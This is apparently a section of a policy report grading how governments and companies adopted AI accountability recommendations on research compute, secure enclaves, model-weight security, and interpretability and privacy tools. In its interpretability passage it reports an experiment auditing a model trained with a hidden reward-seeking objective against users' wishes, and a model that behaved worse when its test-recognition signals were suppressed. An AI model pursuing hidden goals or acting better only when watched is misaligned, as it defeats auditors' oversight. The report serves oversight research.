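The pilot continued after the order that started it had ended. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with a partner in Texas. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre will receive $35 million over five years and that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by the time of the announcement. The award pays for coordination, a website, training and user support. NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, but CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) explains that the hubs' partners must find the computing resources themselves.

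Future funding is uncertain. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut the agency's AI spending to $655 million, from $965 million in its 2025 plan. Congress may not agree. For 2026 it gave NSF's research more than twice what the president had requested, and only 3% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent in law, has support from both parties. Senators reintroduced it in spring 2026 after earlier attempts failed, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

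Britain has concentrated its money on fewer machines. Its AI Research Resource began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller supercomputer in Cambridge, and the government plans to expand the resource's total capacity twentyfold by 2030. At the Bletchley summit, the government promised its AI Safety Institute priority access to the resource. This is closer to the purpose of the 2020 recommendation than most of what NAIRR does, although the institute is a government body rather than an academic one.

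The United States and Britain have both partly adopted the recommendation. Both are graded "independent origin" for influence, because the American proposal was already circulating when the report appeared and the British one came from a government review of the country's computing needs.

### Secure hardware

In 2018, the malicious-use report asked whether AI chips could have features that prevent copying, restrict access or help auditors see what a chip has been doing. The verifiable-claims report made the idea more concrete by building on secure enclaves, which iPhones already used to protect face-recognition data.

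A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer. The design of the chip and its low-level software stop other programs from reading or changing what happens inside, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. The enclave can also prove to a distant user what it is running, through a process called remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip.
2. When a program loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program or its data.
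3. The chip signs the fingerprint with the secret key.
4. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

If an auditor tests a model and publishes the fingerprint of its weights, customers could use attestation to confirm that the company is serving them the same model and not a cheaper or less safe version. Brundage and colleagues were especially interested in a guarantee that a model would never leave a specific chip, which would make it much harder to steal. Attestation shows only that a model is the one somebody examined, not that it is safe, and it requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer.

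#### What chip makers sell

When the 2020 report came out, researchers had run machine learning inside enclaves on ordinary processors, but specialised AI chips had no enclaves. In one experiment the report cites, training a small image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes without one, and the model's accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%.

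Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 as the first graphics processor with this kind of protection, which the industry calls confidential computing. The chip and a secure area on an Intel or AMD processor encrypt the data they exchange. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts data on the fast links between graphics processors, which matters because a large model has to run on several processors at once.

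In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats secure hardware by reading the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to make it look as if Nvidia chips were running protected software when they were not. Because the attack requires physical access to the machine, it is a small worry for a customer whose cloud provider guards its buildings well, but a serious one for a regulator who wants proof from a company that owns the machines and may be cheating.

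#### Use by AI companies

The public claims that companies have used secure hardware to support are mostly about users' privacy. Since 2024, Apple's devices have sent harder AI requests to servers that must first prove they are running software Apple has made available for inspection. Meta and Google have since built similar systems. The companies' privacy claims are verifiable in the 2020 report's sense, because an outside researcher can check the software and show if a claim is false.

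Leading developers have been slower to use secure hardware to support claims about safety. In May 2024, OpenAI called for AI chips that would keep model weights encrypted until they reached the chip. A year later, Anthropic published research on processing customers' data and protecting model weights inside secure hardware. No leading developer appears to offer the public an attested fingerprint showing that the model it sells is the one its auditors tested.

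Chip makers have developed security features for AI chips, as the recommendation asked, so the adoption grade is "full". The report's larger aim was for these features to be used to check developers' claims, which has mostly not happened. The influence grade is "independent origin" because banks, hospitals and other cloud customers wanted confidential computing to protect their own data, and Intel, Google, Microsoft and others had already announced an industry group in 2019 to promote it.

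#### Chip security in Washington

American politicians took up secure hardware for a different purpose, to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have location verification and sellers to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks, and Nvidia later built optional software that performs them using the chips' confidential-computing features.

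Nvidia has argued against compulsory controls, especially "kill switches" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could use them too. Chinese officials summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in a chip it was allowed to sell in China, which suggests that customers abroad may distrust any feature that the US government requires. A location check is less intrusive than a kill switch, but it proves much less than the 2020 report proposed, because it shows a government where a chip is without revealing anything about the model running on it.

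### Protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Both 2023 papers therefore wanted strong security before release as well as after it. Shevlane and colleagues were more specific than Anderljung and colleagues about the controls:

- security red teams that attack all the systems used to develop and run the model
- close monitoring of the model's behaviour
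- isolation from other systems, with tight limits on network access and tools
- a way to disable the model quickly if it behaves unsafely
- checks that nobody has tampered with the model or its infrastructure, and approval by two people for every change.

The listed controls address theft by intruders as well as the risk of a model escaping. The 2023 US order dealt mainly with theft and required none of these controls. It required companies to report on their security, and a company with poor security would have met that requirement by describing it accurately.

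In their White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to employees who needed it, and to set up programmes to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues found less public evidence of compliance on this subject than on any other.

#### How much security is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in May 2024, gave companies a common scale. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to intercepting hardware on its way to a data centre, and defines five levels of security by the attacker they should withstand:

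| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind's framework now uses this scale and recommends a level based on a model's capabilities.

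Anthropic's third safety level, which it applied to Claude Opus 4, is meant to stop most attackers other than states. Anthropic listed more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested the same requirement for changes to a system. Shortly before applying the level, Anthropic narrowed its definition so that it no longer required protection against some employees with lasting access to the systems that process weights. This made the level easier to meet, but those employees are among the people best placed to steal a model.

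Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it over the network would take 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or almost 12 days, and security staff would have that long to notice. The limit does little to stop someone who can physically remove a disk containing the weights.

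Some of these promises now have legal backing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and the machines they run on, and the code of practice requires developers to state which attackers they are defending against. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. These laws partly adopt the papers' advice, and their influence grade is "timing only". The grade for the companies' own practices is "independent origin", because the companies had a strong commercial reason to protect their most valuable trade secret anyway.

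Outsiders still know little about how well companies protect model weights. Publishing full details would help attackers, so a confidential audit is the obvious way to check, but the compliance audits that Illinois will require may not test security in depth. The weights also need increasingly strong protection. The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that attackers with a comparable model could try more complicated break-ins than before.

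The break-ins of 2026 showed how much the isolation and network limits recommended by Shevlane and colleagues mattered. OpenAI adopted part of that advice only after the break-ins had caused damage, when it cut off live internet access during training.

Protecting weights also does not stop a competitor from copying a model's abilities by training on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Defending against this requires checks on customers, which data centre security does not provide.

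### Interpretability and privacy tools

The verifiable-claims report predicted that interpretability would become a key part of audits in sensitive fields. It said a good explanation of a model's behaviour must teach people something and reflect what the model actually does. An explanation that people could learn from but that didn't reflect the model's actual behaviour could give an auditor false confidence.

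Governments have funded interpretability research but have not required its use. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for investment in the field, and NSF lists it among more than a dozen AI topics that the agency intends to support in 2027. Much of the best-known work comes from companies, above all Anthropic.

An Anthropic experiment published in March 2025 tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. Researchers had trained the model to do whatever its training process seemed to reward, even when users would not want it. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result is better evidence for giving auditors deep access than for interpretability alone.

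Anthropic used such tools again before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test, it behaved worse in some cases. Both examples are close to what the report proposed, except that the developer organised the audits. Most outside evaluators lack the access to weights that these methods need. Adoption is partial, and the influence grade is "independent origin" because the field was already active in 2020.

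Privacy-preserving machine learning lets people learn from data without exposing it. Federated learning trains a model on many phones or in many hospitals, which send back changes to the model but keep the raw data. Encrypted computation works on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is much slower. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide individuals. Brundage and colleagues explain it with a survey in which each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer honestly, and on tails they flip again and let the result determine their answer. If 30% of people would truthfully say yes, about 40% will say yes (half of 30%, plus a quarter of everyone). A researcher can work backwards from 40% to 30%, but cannot tell whether any one person's answer was honest.

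Section 9 of the 2023 US executive order directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, and NSF to fund a network of privacy researchers. NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025, after Trump revoked the order. They partly meet the report's recommendation for common standards, but no American rule requires AI developers to use these tools. The noise that differential privacy adds during training also makes models worse. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, and said it performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

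The report suggested that encryption could let a company share a sensitive model for an audit without revealing it. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried something similar with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using a secure enclave. The enclave received a model from one side and test questions from the other, and neither side could see what the other had supplied. This would also address evaluators' fear that companies will train on their questions. But the trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so it showed only that the method works with material that isn't secret. The influence grade for privacy tools in general is "independent origin", because OpenMined and several companies were already developing them. This trial is more closely connected to the report, because OpenMined's founder, Andrew Trask, co-wrote the report.
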